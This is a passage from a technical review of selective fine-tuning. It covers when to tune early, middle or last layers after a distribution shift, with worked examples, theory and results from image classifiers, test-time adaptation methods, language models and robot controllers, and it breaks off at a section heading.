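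A small example shows how this happens. Each input has three numbers, and the correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$, with weights $(1, 1, 2)$. In the source data, $x_3$ is always zero. The network has one hidden unit with input weights $b$ and output weight $v$, and training on the source has produced $b = (1, 1, 0)$ and $v = 1$. Its effective weights are the product $vb = (1, 1, 0)$, which gives the correct output for every source input. The target sample has two examples, $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ with label 1 and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$ with label 2. The target distribution also includes $e_2 = (0,1,0)$, but it happens to be missing from the sample.

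When only the first layer changes, each example moves $b$ along the example's own direction, in proportion to the error on that example. The error on $e_1$ is already zero, so only the third entry changes. Training ends at $b = (1, 1, 2)$, which is correct for every input.

When both layers change, write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $vb$. With very small steps, $v$ changes at the rate $-g \cdot b$ and $b$ at the rate $-vg$. It follows that $v^2$ and $|b|^2$ both change at the rate $-2v\,(g \cdot b)$, so the difference between them never changes. At the start it is $1 - 2 = -1$. At the end the network fits both examples, which requires $vb_1 = 1$ and $vb_3 = 2$, while $b_2$ is still 1 because no example moved it. Therefore

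$$v^2 - \left(\frac{1}{v^2} + 1 + \frac{4}{v^2}\right) = -1, \qquad v^4 = 5, \qquad v \approx 1.50.$$

| Input | In the target sample? | Correct output | Before tuning | First layer tuned | Both layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_2$ | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| $e_3$ | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient descent raises the output for $e_3$ partly by raising $v$, which multiplies every output. For $e_1$, the sample forces $b_1$ to fall to compensate, but nothing compensates for $e_2$, which the network had right before tuning. Stopping early does not help, because the output for $e_2$ gets worse as the output for $e_3$ improves.

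Changing fewer weights does not fully explain the advantage. Tuning the first layer here leaves three of the four weights free to change and freezes only the one that affects every input. Two general theories of overfitting support small repairs but do not identify which layers to change. *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022) derives a limit on the gap between training error and error on new data that tightens as fewer weights are tuned, although tuning too few will not fit the data. *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024) derives a similar limit for tuning a chosen subset of layers.

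The harm from full fine-tuning depends on the true weight of $x_3$ and on the training examples. If that weight is $w$ instead of 2, the result becomes $v^4 = 1 + w^2$, so with $w = 0.5$ the output for $e_2$ is only 6% too high. Adding $e_2$ as a third example would remove the error.

The proof also requires more than $10\,d_{\text{new}}\log(2/\delta)$ examples, but fewer examples than there are source directions. Here $d_{\text{new}}$ is the number of new directions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For one new direction and 95% certainty, that means at least 37 examples and at least 38 source directions. The theorem therefore covers samples large enough to reveal the new directions but too small to recheck everything the network learned from the source data. This agrees with the experiments on corrupted images, where the first block's lead shrank as target data increased.

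### Feature distortion, and training the head first

The example is a case of the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described in 2022. In their version, the distortion starts because a new head has random weights. They prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning outside the directions covered by the training data. This bound holds throughout training and grows with the distance between the initial head and the correct one. They also compared the methods after choosing each one's learning rate and stopping point by its accuracy on the shifted test data, which evaluations don't normally allow. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

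They propose training only the head first (linear probing), then fine-tuning the whole network. If the pretrained features are perfect, the second stage provably leaves them undistorted. Across the ten datasets, the two-step method averaged 68.9% accuracy on shifted data, higher than linear probing or full fine-tuning alone. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning.

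But linear probing first would not help in the three-number example. With $b = (1, 1, 0)$, the feature for $e_3$ is zero, so no value of $v$ can improve the output for $e_3$, and probing leaves $v$ at 1. Full fine-tuning then starts from the same point as before and ends with the same error. A good initial head prevents distortion only if the old features are nearly sufficient for the new task.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ReLU networks. In its model, the correct answer depends on $m + 1$ features. Pretraining has taught the network $m$ of them and left one spare hidden unit with tiny weights, which must learn the last. Linear probing gives the old features the wrong weights in the head because they partly compensate for the missing one. Full fine-tuning then has to correct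 those weights, which distorts the old features. In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, probing first delayed the distortion, but it ended up about as large as under full fine-tuning alone.

The proposed method tunes both layers but lets the head learn much faster. In the limiting case, the head is always the best one for the current features. Each hidden unit then keeps its length and turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that length, so the tiny spare unit turns quickly towards the missing feature while the others barely move. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension $d$, however many features the network already has, whereas learning all the features from scratch would need on the order of $md$ examples. The proof assumes that the known features are exactly right and perpendicular to one another, and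 that $d$ is large compared with $m^2$.

This result suggests that whole layers may be too coarse a unit of repair. Only one hidden unit has to change in the end, and the other units in the same layer should stay as they are. A fast head is not always safe, either. In the three-number example, an infinitely fast head would end at $v = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, which makes the output for $e_2$ even worse because all three directions share a single head weight. In Boursier and Flammarion's model, each feature has its own head weight.

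The scale of the head also matters. If the same pretrained function were written as $v = 2$ and $b = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the output for $e_2$ would end at 1.09 instead of 1.50, because a larger $v$ means smaller changes in $b$ suffice. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) finds the same effect in a theory that covers Transformers, and attributes part of the benefit of probing first to the larger head weights that probing produces.

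### The causal argument

Lee and colleagues also draw on research on causality for a more general reason to expect local repairs. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, data come from a chain of separate processes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) divides the principle into two claims: changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes a related hypothesis, sparse mechanism shift, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually involve only a few of the mechanisms.

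The steps that produce a photograph might run from the class "vegetable" to a subtype such as cauliflower, then to a particular shape and surface, and finally through a camera to pixels. A classifier reverses these steps. If three steps $g_3 \circ g_2 \circ g_1$ produce an image, the reverse process is $g_1^{-1} \circ g_2^{-1} \circ g_3^{-1}$, which undoes the last step first. A change of camera should therefore require changing the first stage of the classifier, while a change of subtypes should require changing a later stage. Lee and colleagues present this as an intuition and do not prove it for deep networks.

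Some direct evidence supports matching the place of the repair to the place of the shift when inputs are corrupted. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) trained a network on handwritten characters and then corrupted the images. The corruption markedly changed the distribution of activity in every layer, but updating only the first layer brought the distributions in all the later layers close to their original state. Matching distributions do not prove that each character regained its old features, but the later layers evidently needed little repair.

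The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a network's layers correspond to the steps of the causal chain. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that only parts of a model need to adapt if the model follows the causal structure; otherwise the whole model needs fine-tuning. An ordinary classifier learns to predict labels from inputs, and nothing in its training requires each layer to reverse one causal step. The progression from edges in early layers to objects in later ones suggests a rough correspondence at best.

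Shifts need not be sparse either. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) places sparse change in the middle of a range that ends with every mechanism shifting at once. The move from Brazilian to Italian vineyards seems closer to that end.

How well the class-frequency correction suits a problem also depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that when the input causes the label, a shift is unlikely to alter $p(y)$ while leaving $p(x \mid y)$ intact, because $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ would both have to change in ways that happened to match. The correction therefore suits diagnosis from symptoms, which the disease causes, better than prediction from risk factors, which cause the disease.

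### How far a two-layer argument reaches

Even in Lee and colleagues' own model, the place of the shift does not always decide the place of the repair. They count a change of brightness among the input shifts that Proposition 1 covers, but the last layer can repair it. Multiplying every input by a positive number $c$ also multiplies the network's output by $c$, so dividing $v$ by $c$ repairs the shift exactly. With few examples, tuning only the last layer is the better repair. Suppose that $v = 1$, $b = (1, 1)$, all inputs have doubled, and we tune on the single example $(2, 0)$ with label 1. The unseen input $(0, 2)$ should also give 1. Tuning only the last layer sets $v$ to 0.5 and gives 1, while tuning both layers gives 1.41 and tuning only the first gives 2.

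Here every direction needs the same correction. Changing $v$ affects every direction at once, whereas the first layer would have to learn the correction separately for each. In the earlier example only one direction needed correcting, so the freedom to change $v$ did harm. When data are scarce, the choice of layer therefore depends on how its changes carry over to inputs outside the sample. Real classifiers are more complicated because they contain constants and normalisation layers, and multiplying all the final scores by the same positive number would not change which one is largest. But the example exposes a gap in the theory. The target data in Theorem 1 are old inputs mixed with inputs in new directions, not corrupted copies of the old ones, so Lee and colleagues have no proof that tuning the first layer beats full fine-tuning on the corruptions in Proposition 1.

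Many real corruptions also fall outside the proposition. Pixelation replaces each patch of an image with its average, and if the label depends on detail within the patch, no layer can recover that detail. Four of the 14 corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C experiment are random noise, which differs from image to image and so does not correspond to any fixed $A$. Blur can be mathematically invertible and still be hard to reverse. If it mixes two neighbouring pixels in the proportions 51 to 49, reversing it magnifies the difference between them fiftyfold, along with any error in that difference.

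Convolutional networks are further restricted because their first layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it cannot represent every matrix $BA^{-1}$. Consider a blur that adds to each pixel half the value of its left neighbour. The filter that reverses it has the weights $1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac14, -\tfrac18$ and so on without end. A filter three pixels wide can hold only the first three weights, so each restored pixel still includes an eighth of the value of the pixel three places to its left. The experiments tuned a whole block of several convolutional layers, which can combine information over a wider area. This makes success more plausible, but it also means the experiments match the theorem's setting less closely.

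These proofs assume error-free labels, and the proof that full fine-tuning fails covers only networks with a single hidden unit. A larger limitation is the depth of the networks they cover. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extend the negative half of Proposition 1 to networks of any depth. If the frozen early layers give identical outputs for two inputs that need different answers, no change to the later layers can separate them. Zeng and Lee also prove that when the frozen weights are random, tuning every layer except the first will almost certainly fail to reproduce a given one-layer network exactly. Exact reproduction is a strict requirement, and trained weights are not random, but the general argument still shows that a repair must include some layer at or before the point where the network loses a distinction it needs.

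Tuning a middle block can be enough only if the layers before it preserve whatever identifies the new subtypes and the frozen layers after it can turn some output of the block into the right scores. These conditions explain how tuning a middle block could work, but not why it should work better than tuning its neighbours, as it did for new subtypes of animals. No theorem seems to show that, and the mathematics quickly becomes difficult because the gradient for a middle layer contains products of several weight matrices. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) analyses this only for three-layer networks without ReLU, over two steps of training from random weights. The case for repairing the middle after a feature-level shift therefore rests on experiments and on the causal analogy.

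## How can the right layers be chosen, with or without labels?

The dependable way to choose a block is to try each one and keep the one that does best on held-out target images, as Lee and colleagues did. This requires no theory of the shift, which helps because no theorem identifies the block to repair when a class gains new subtypes, and the type of a real shift is not given in advance. But it takes as many tuning runs as there are blocks, and far more if the candidates are finer than whole blocks. A network with 50 separately tunable layers has 1,275 contiguous stretches of layers and over $10^{15}$ subsets.

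Telling the blocks apart also requires enough held-out images. For a network that is right 90% of the time, accuracy on 100 images has a standard error of 3 points. On five of the seven main datasets, that is larger than the best block's lead over full fine-tuning, although comparing blocks on the same images removes some of the noise. Other methods use less compute by trying to identify the layers during a single run or before tuning starts.

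### Two gradient rules

Lee and colleagues tested two rules of this kind. Both give a score to each tensor, meaning one layer's array of weights or its array of constants. The first score is the relative gradient norm,

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2},$$

where $\theta$ is the tensor and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A high value means that the loss calls for a large change relative to the tensor's current size. At each pass through the data, the method (Auto-RGN) rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each tensor's learning rate by its score. No tensor needs a yes-or-no decision, and there is no extra setting to tune.

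The second score, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, measures whether different images call for the same change. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient for weight $j$ on image $i$, the score is

$$\text{SNR} = \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{\big(\text{mean}_i\, g_{ij}\big)^2}{\text{var}_i\, g_{ij}}\right].$$

(The printed formula swaps the two indices, so it does not match the description beside it.) Auto-SNR freezes every tensor whose rescaled score falls below a threshold, which is another setting to tune. The table compares both rules with full fine-tuning and the best block, again in per cent.

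| Dataset | All layers | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 79.9 | 81.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 87.7 | 17.3 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | 88.0 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 86.2 |

Among six methods that need only one tuning run, Auto-RGN had the best average rank, 1.29, against 2.71 for full fine-tuning and 4.14 for Auto-SNR. The other three either unfroze the layers gradually or penalised movement away from the source weights. However, Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.8 for tuning the best block alone. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the last layer was the best choice, Auto-RGN gained nothing.

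Auto-RGN's shortfall on CIFAR-Flip may simply be due to its limited learning rates. Its scores never exceed 1, so it can lower a layer's learning rate but not raise it. It therefore could not use the much higher rates that Lee and colleagues allowed when tuning the last layer alone.

Lee and colleagues do not explain why Auto-SNR collapsed to 17.3%. One possible reason is that the correct repair looks noisy by this measure. When a confident network is trained on an image with a swapped label, the update changes only two of the ten rows in the last layer, lowering the old class's score and raising the new one's. Each row therefore gets almost no gradient from about four images in five, and the rest push it in opposite directions. The same overall repair suits every image, yet the gradient for each weight varies greatly from image to image. The rule may therefore have frozen the last layer,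 which most needed to change.

Auto-RGN did much better when Lee and colleagues added noise to one block of a ResNet-26. It gave the damaged block the highest weights and restored accuracy to 92.0–92.8% whichever block was damaged, roughly matching the result of tuning that block alone.

### Why a large gradient need not mark the layer at fault

The relative gradient norm depends on how a network's scale is divided between its layers, and that division can be arbitrary. In the earlier brightness example, a network with $b = (1, 1)$ and $v = 1$ receives inputs twice as large as before, and the only tuning example is $(2, 0)$ with label 1. The output is 2, so the error is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 for $v$ and $(2, 0)$ for $b$. The relative gradient norms are $2/1 = 2$ for the last layer and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the first, so the rule selects the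 last layer, which is the better one to change.

The same network can also be written with $b = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $v = 2$. Every output stays the same, and changing the last layer is still the better repair. But the ratios are now 0.5 for the last layer and 5.66 for the first, so the rule wrongly selects the first. Normalisation layers do not remove the problem, because doubling all the weights that feed into one leaves its output unchanged but divides their relative gradient norm by four.

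The gradient is also the wrong quantity to use, because it measures how quickly a small change would lower the loss on the tuning sample, whereas a repair has to work on images outside that sample. A layer can have a large gradient because it could compensate for a fault elsewhere, as the third block did when the noise was in the last layer. In the experiment behind Pasichnyk's withdrawn claim, layers chosen by gradient were no better than layers chosen at random.

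*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses gradients the other way round. For each batch of test images, it selects the layer with the *smallest* gradient norm, on the ground that this layer already fits the data best. This does not directly contradict Auto-RGN, because the candidates are alternative layers on top of a shared encoder and the chosen layer also makes the prediction. But it shows that how to interpret a gradient's size depends on what the chosen layer is for.

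### Searching over blocks and learning rates

*Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026) introduces BioTune, which automates the search over blocks. BioTune divides a ResNet-50 into six blocks and gives each a number $\nu_b$ between 0 and 1. A seventh number sets a threshold, and blocks at or below it stay frozen. The others train at the base learning rate multiplied by $10^{2(\nu_b - 0.5)}$, a factor between 0.1 and 10.

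An evolutionary algorithm searches for the seven numbers that give the highest validation accuracy. It starts with ten random settings, keeps the best three, and combines and randomly alters settings to produce the rest of the next generation. With ten generations and three random seeds per setting, the search takes roughly 300 training runs, although each generation uses only a third of the data to save time.

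BioTune had the highest accuracy on eight of nine datasets. Compared with full fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 91.7% on types of flower, from 58.7% to 64.4% on types of aircraft and from 78.9% to 82.9% on skin lesions, but by about half a percentage point or less on digits and everyday objects. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Davila and colleagues tested its five best settings and reported the highest result. Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning on five of the datasets and lost on four, a weaker record than in Lee and colleagues' tests.

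The gains on flowers and aircraft probably came mostly from the learning rates, since BioTune trained over 99% of the network's parameters on both. Freezing a ResNet-50's first layers would hardly change that figure, though, because they hold so few parameters. The search tended to favour early blocks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and late blocks for flowers, aircraft, textures and skin lesions. Davila and colleagues take this as agreement with the original pattern, but they were teaching an ImageNet-trained network new sets of classes, not repairing it after a controlled shift in a task it already performed.

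### Sensitivity and similarity in language models

A cheaper selector looks only at what each layer does to its input. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, use it to decide which layers of a language model to train on mathematics or programming. They start from the empirical Fisher score. Let $g_{ij}$ now stand for the gradient, with respect to weight $j$, of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. The score of layer $l$ is the average square of these gradients over all the examples and all the weights in the layer:

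$$I_l = \underset{i,\; j \in l}{\text{mean}}\; g_{ij}^2.$$

The theoretical version, the Fisher information matrix $F$, measures how much the model's predictions change after a small change $\delta$ in its weights. The divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$, so small changes to a layer with a high score have large effects on the predictions.

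Computing the score requires correct answers and backpropagation. Pang and colleagues replace it with the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each layer, measured at the last token (roughly, the last word or word fragment) of the input. A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changed the vector's direction. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$I_l \ge A_l\,(1 - s_l),$$

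where $s_l$ is the average similarity and $A_l$ is a positive number. So a layer that turns its input more has a higher guaranteed minimum sensitivity. Since $A_l$ differs between layers, the inequality does not prove that the two measures rank layers alike. The evidence for that is empirical: across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91.

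Their method trains only layers with a similarity below 0.85, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them. Measuring the similarities on 100 inputs took 2.8 seconds for a model with three billion parameters. Average accuracy in mathematics was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than with LoRA in every layer. The benefit was larger on common-sense questions, which were not part of the training, where accuracy was 6.0 to 14.3 points higher. In the three-billion-parameter model, training every layer on mathematics lowered common-sense accuracy from 59.1% to 43.8%, while training the selected layers lowered it only to 58.1%.

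A control that trains randomly chosen layers separates the effect of choosing layers well from the effect of training fewer of them. In the smallest model, training the selected layers gave 52.2% in mathematics, the new task, and 31.8% in common sense, which measured retention. Training the same number of random layers gave 51.4% and 27.1%. The choice of layers therefore mattered much more for retention than for learning the new task.

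Pang and colleagues did not test a distribution shift within one task. A selector that uses only inputs cannot detect some of these shifts. For example, CIFAR-Flip contains the same images as CIFAR-10 but with swapped labels, so any score computed from the images alone would be identical for both and could not show that the last layer had to change.

High sensitivity also does not imply that a layer is wrong, because sensitivity measures the effect of a change, and whether the change is desirable depends on the data and the loss. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that Pang and colleagues use for comparison, uses Fisher information to find the weights to which earlier tasks are most sensitive and holds them in place. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers freezing a layer when its Fisher-weighted contribution stops changing, however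 large or small that contribution is, and warns that freezing can suppress adaptation to the new task.

### Learning from confidence when there are no labels

In test-time adaptation, a network has to adjust to unlabelled images while it is already in use. Many methods do this by making its predictions more confident. If the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy of its prediction is

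$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Gradient descent on the entropy therefore raises the probability of whichever class is already more probable. This helps if that class is usually the correct one and the corruption has only lowered the network's confidence. It can't help with CIFAR-Flip, where the network assigns high probability to the wrong class.

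Another weakness of entropy minimisation is that a network can reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) points out that training on correct labels rules out this degenerate solution. In its system for smart glasses, a host computer makes corrupted copies of stored, labelled images and tunes the network on them, so nobody has to annotate new images. When no labels are available, one safeguard is SHOT, a method described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). It lowers the entropy of each prediction but raises the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, which discourages the network from assigning every image to one class.

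Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing layers could also prevent the damage. They used MEMO, which adapts the network to one image at a time. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the network's predictions for them, and takes one or two gradient steps to lower the entropy of the average. They compared the original MEMO, which resets the network after each image, with an "online" version that keeps every change.

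| Layers allowed to change | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First two layers | 69.0 | 75.5 | not tested | not tested |
| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The first-block row for CIFAR-10-C also includes the layer before that block. In the online version, changing only the early part of the network worked best on both sets of corrupted images, as it had with labels. The largest gains on CIFAR-10-C were for noise. Under Gaussian noise, changing only the first layer raised accuracy from 51.6% to 68.1%, while changing every layer left it at 51.5%.

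When the model was reset after every image, the ranking reversed and changing all layers worked best. One or two steps on a single image leave little time for errors to build up, and changing more weights has a larger effect on the prediction. Freezing the later layers seems to help mainly by keeping small errors from accumulating over many images. Both versions used the same type of corruption, so the corruption type alone could not have determined the best layers to change.

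The collapse to 1.8% on ImageNet-C may be partly due to the settings, which Lee and colleagues took from the original MEMO paper without tuning them for that dataset. MEMO resets the network after every image, and a learning rate that is safe for a single step may be too high for 2,000 images in a row. On CIFAR-10-C, where they chose the settings using 1,000 of the corrupted images, changing all layers online was better than making no change. Changing early layers online could also reduce accuracy. On foggy ImageNet images, changing the first layer lowered it from 55.2% to 46.5%.

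### Changing normalisation layers and freezing deep ones

Test-time adaptation methods most often restrict updates by parameter type rather than by depth. Tent (Wang et al., 2020) minimises entropy by changing only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ in the network's normalisation layers, which output $y = \gamma x + \beta$ for a normalised feature $x$. According to *MixTTA* (2026), Tent freezes all the other weights to avoid overfitting and collapse. Normalisation layers occur throughout the network, so Tent can make small adjustments at every depth. Lee and colleagues also tried freezing some layers under Tent, but this "did not produce expected results" and they dropped it. The benefit of tuning early layers may therefore depend on being able to change all of their weights.

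Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) combined the two kinds of restriction in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. Their method, SAR, changes only normalisation parameters and also freezes the deepest part of the network (the last of four blocks in a ResNet-50, and blocks 9 to 11 in a vision transformer). They freeze these layers because they consider deep layers more sensitive and more important to what the original network can do. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, treat high sensitivity as a reason to train a layer. The difference may come from the training signal. Changing a sensitive layer improves the network quickly when the training labels are correct, but when the network trains on its own guesses, errors in that layer can do the most harm.

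SAR also skips images with high entropy, because many of them produce large, unreliable gradients. It looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the entropy, and it restores the original parameters if average entropy falls too low. Niu and colleagues tested it on severely corrupted ImageNet images that arrived one class after another, which makes a network more likely to predict a single class. A ResNet-50 scored 30.6% without adaptation, 22.0% with Tent and 37.2% with SAR. For the vision transformer, the figures were 29.9%, 47.3% and 58.0%.

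It is unclear how much of this improvement came from freezing the deep layers. When Niu and colleagues added the three safeguards one at a time, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 37.0% on the ResNet and from 47.6% to 58.2% on the transformer, but they did not test the freezing separately in this way. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), again found that skipping unreliable images and seeking stable weights prevented most failures, with exceptions such as snow and frost on the transformer.

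The type of normalisation matters as well. Both networks in that comparison normalise each image separately. Batch normalisation, which is more common in ResNets, uses the mean and variance of all the images in a batch, and these become unreliable when the batch is small or unbalanced. When it adapted to one image at a time, Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 0.1%.

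More recent work suggests collapse is avoidable under milder conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent and two related methods through 256 consecutive batches from CIFAR-10-C, with changing corruptions and no resets, and none collapsed. That dataset has ten classes, compared with ImageNet's thousand, and a longer stream could still cause collapse. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) also changes only the normalisation parameters, but searches for good values without computing gradients. Its method stops adapting when further changes seem unnecessary, which helped cut running time by more than half compared with earlier gradient-free methods.

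### Choosing layers while the images arrive

Other test-time methods adjust the choice of layers during adaptation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes two such methods. LAW uses Fisher information to weight each layer's updates. PALM selects layers according to the uncertainty of the network's predictions, then gives higher learning rates to parameters whose sensitivity is low and varies over time.

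Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, look at the direction of a layer's changes instead. Their method, GALA, records how far each layer has moved in total, $T$, and compares this with the next proposed update, $u$:

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{u \cdot (u + T)}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert u + T \rVert}.$$

Suppose a layer has moved by $(3, 0)$. The cosine between its next update and its total movement, including that update, is 1 if the update is $(1, 0)$ but only 0.32 if it is $(0, 1)$. GALA changes only the layer with the highest cosine, or no layer if every cosine is below 0.75. It restarts its measurement of total movement every 20 steps so that a layer can change direction.

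Sahoo and colleagues tested it on four image collections in which one domain, such as sketches or an unfamiliar location, is absent from the training data. They used two methods of learning without labels, SHOT and pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's own predictions as correct. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Network and method | No adaptation | All layers | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR | GALA |
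|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pseudo-labels | 64.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-18, SHOT | 64.8 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-50, pseudo-labels | 67.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-50, SHOT | 67.9 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 69.2 |

Changing every layer gave worse results than leaving the network unchanged in all four cases. Auto-RGN prevented much of this damage but did better than the unchanged network in only one case. GALA did better in all four, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. However, Sahoo and colleagues report results for the best settings they found, which would be harder to identify without labels.

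They also tuned each block of the ResNet-18 separately. The best block differed between domains of the same dataset, and within one domain it could differ between SHOT and pseudo-labels. So even complete knowledge of the shift would not be enough to choose which block to tune without labels, because the best block also depends on the training objective.

On shifts picked because the blocks differed most, always tuning the best block gave 64.1% accuracy and always tuning the worst gave 43.5%. Tuning a random block gave 53.1%, about the same as tuning all of them. GALA reached 59.4%, a little over halfway from the random choice to the best one.

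## Does the pattern hold beyond image classifiers?

An image classifier passes every input through one chain of layers, so the location of a shift can only mean its depth in that chain. Other networks have separate parts for different inputs. A robot controller, for example, may process camera images in one part and a written instruction in another, then combine the two to choose a movement. If the location of a shift determines which layers must change, retraining the image part should repair a change in lighting, and retraining the language part should repair a change in how instructions are worded.

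In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) tested this on five such controllers, called vision-language-action models, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters. They divided each model into three to six regions based on its architecture, such as the vision encoder, the language backbone and the action head, which outputs the movements.

### How far each region moves

Syed and colleagues created five shifts in simulated manipulation tasks. The appearance shift tinted the camera images, faded their colours and added noise. The spatial shift added clutter and hid part of the workspace. The new-object shift replaced the shapes and materials of objects. In the instruction shift, a language model reworded the commands without changing their meaning. The combined shift applied all four.

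For each shift, they tuned one region $r$ at a time on 20 demonstrations per task, with everything else frozen, and measured how far its weights moved from $\theta_r$ to their final values $\theta_r^*$:

$$\rho(r) = \frac{\lVert \theta_r^* - \theta_r \rVert}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}.$$

They call this the adaptation cost. If a region had only two weights, which moved from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 4.5)$, the cost would be $0.5/5 = 0.1$.

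The amount of adaptation needed varied about tenfold between regions of the same model. The vision encoder needed the most when appearance changed, and the language backbone needed the most when instructions were reworded. New objects required adapting both the vision encoder and the action head, since a new shape also needs a new grip. Simulated clutter mainly required adapting the action head, because the target stayed visible but the arm had to take a different path. For each shift, the region that needed the most adaptation was the same in all five models, and a second set of tasks gave the same result for all 25 combinations of model and shift.

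How far a region moves is only a proxy for how much it needs to change. A large region may move a long way to compensate for a fault elsewhere, as the third block of a ResNet did for noise in the last layer. The distance also depends on the training settings, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Still, regions that moved further tended to restore more of the robot's success when tuned alone, with a median rank correlation of 0.87.

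### Predicting the cost from ten observations

Measuring $\rho$ takes one tuning run per region, which a selection method should avoid. Syed and colleagues therefore estimate it without tuning, using ten unlabelled observations, each an image with its instruction. Their diagnostic combines two scores.

One score is $(1 - \text{CKA}) \times \bar F$, where CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar the region's features on the new observations are to stored features from the source data, and $\bar F$ is the region's average Fisher sensitivity. A region therefore scores high if its features have changed and its weights strongly affect the output.

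The other score needs no source features. It treats the model's own output as the correct answer, adds noise where the gradient would otherwise be zero, and measures the size of the gradient in each region. For the two models that use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, it also measures how much the features vary when dropout is on.

After rescaling, the diagnostic blends the comparison score $D_1$ with the gradient score $D_2$:

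$$D(r) = w\,D_1(r) + (1 - w)\,D_2(r), \qquad w = e^{-d(r)},$$

where $d(r)$ is the distance between the distributions of the region's source and target features. At a distance of 0.1 the comparison with the source gets 90% of the weight, and at a distance of 2 it gets only 14%, because sensitivities measured on source data become unreliable when the features are very different.

The median rank correlation between $D$ and the measured cost was 0.91. The comparison score alone reached 0.77, the gradient score alone 0.82, and a simple comparison of average features 0.40. These correlations are coarse because one of the models has only three regions, so its rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Like the cosine-similarity selector for language models, the diagnostic cannot detect a shift that changes only the correct answers, because its inputs don't include them.

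### Dividing a budget between regions

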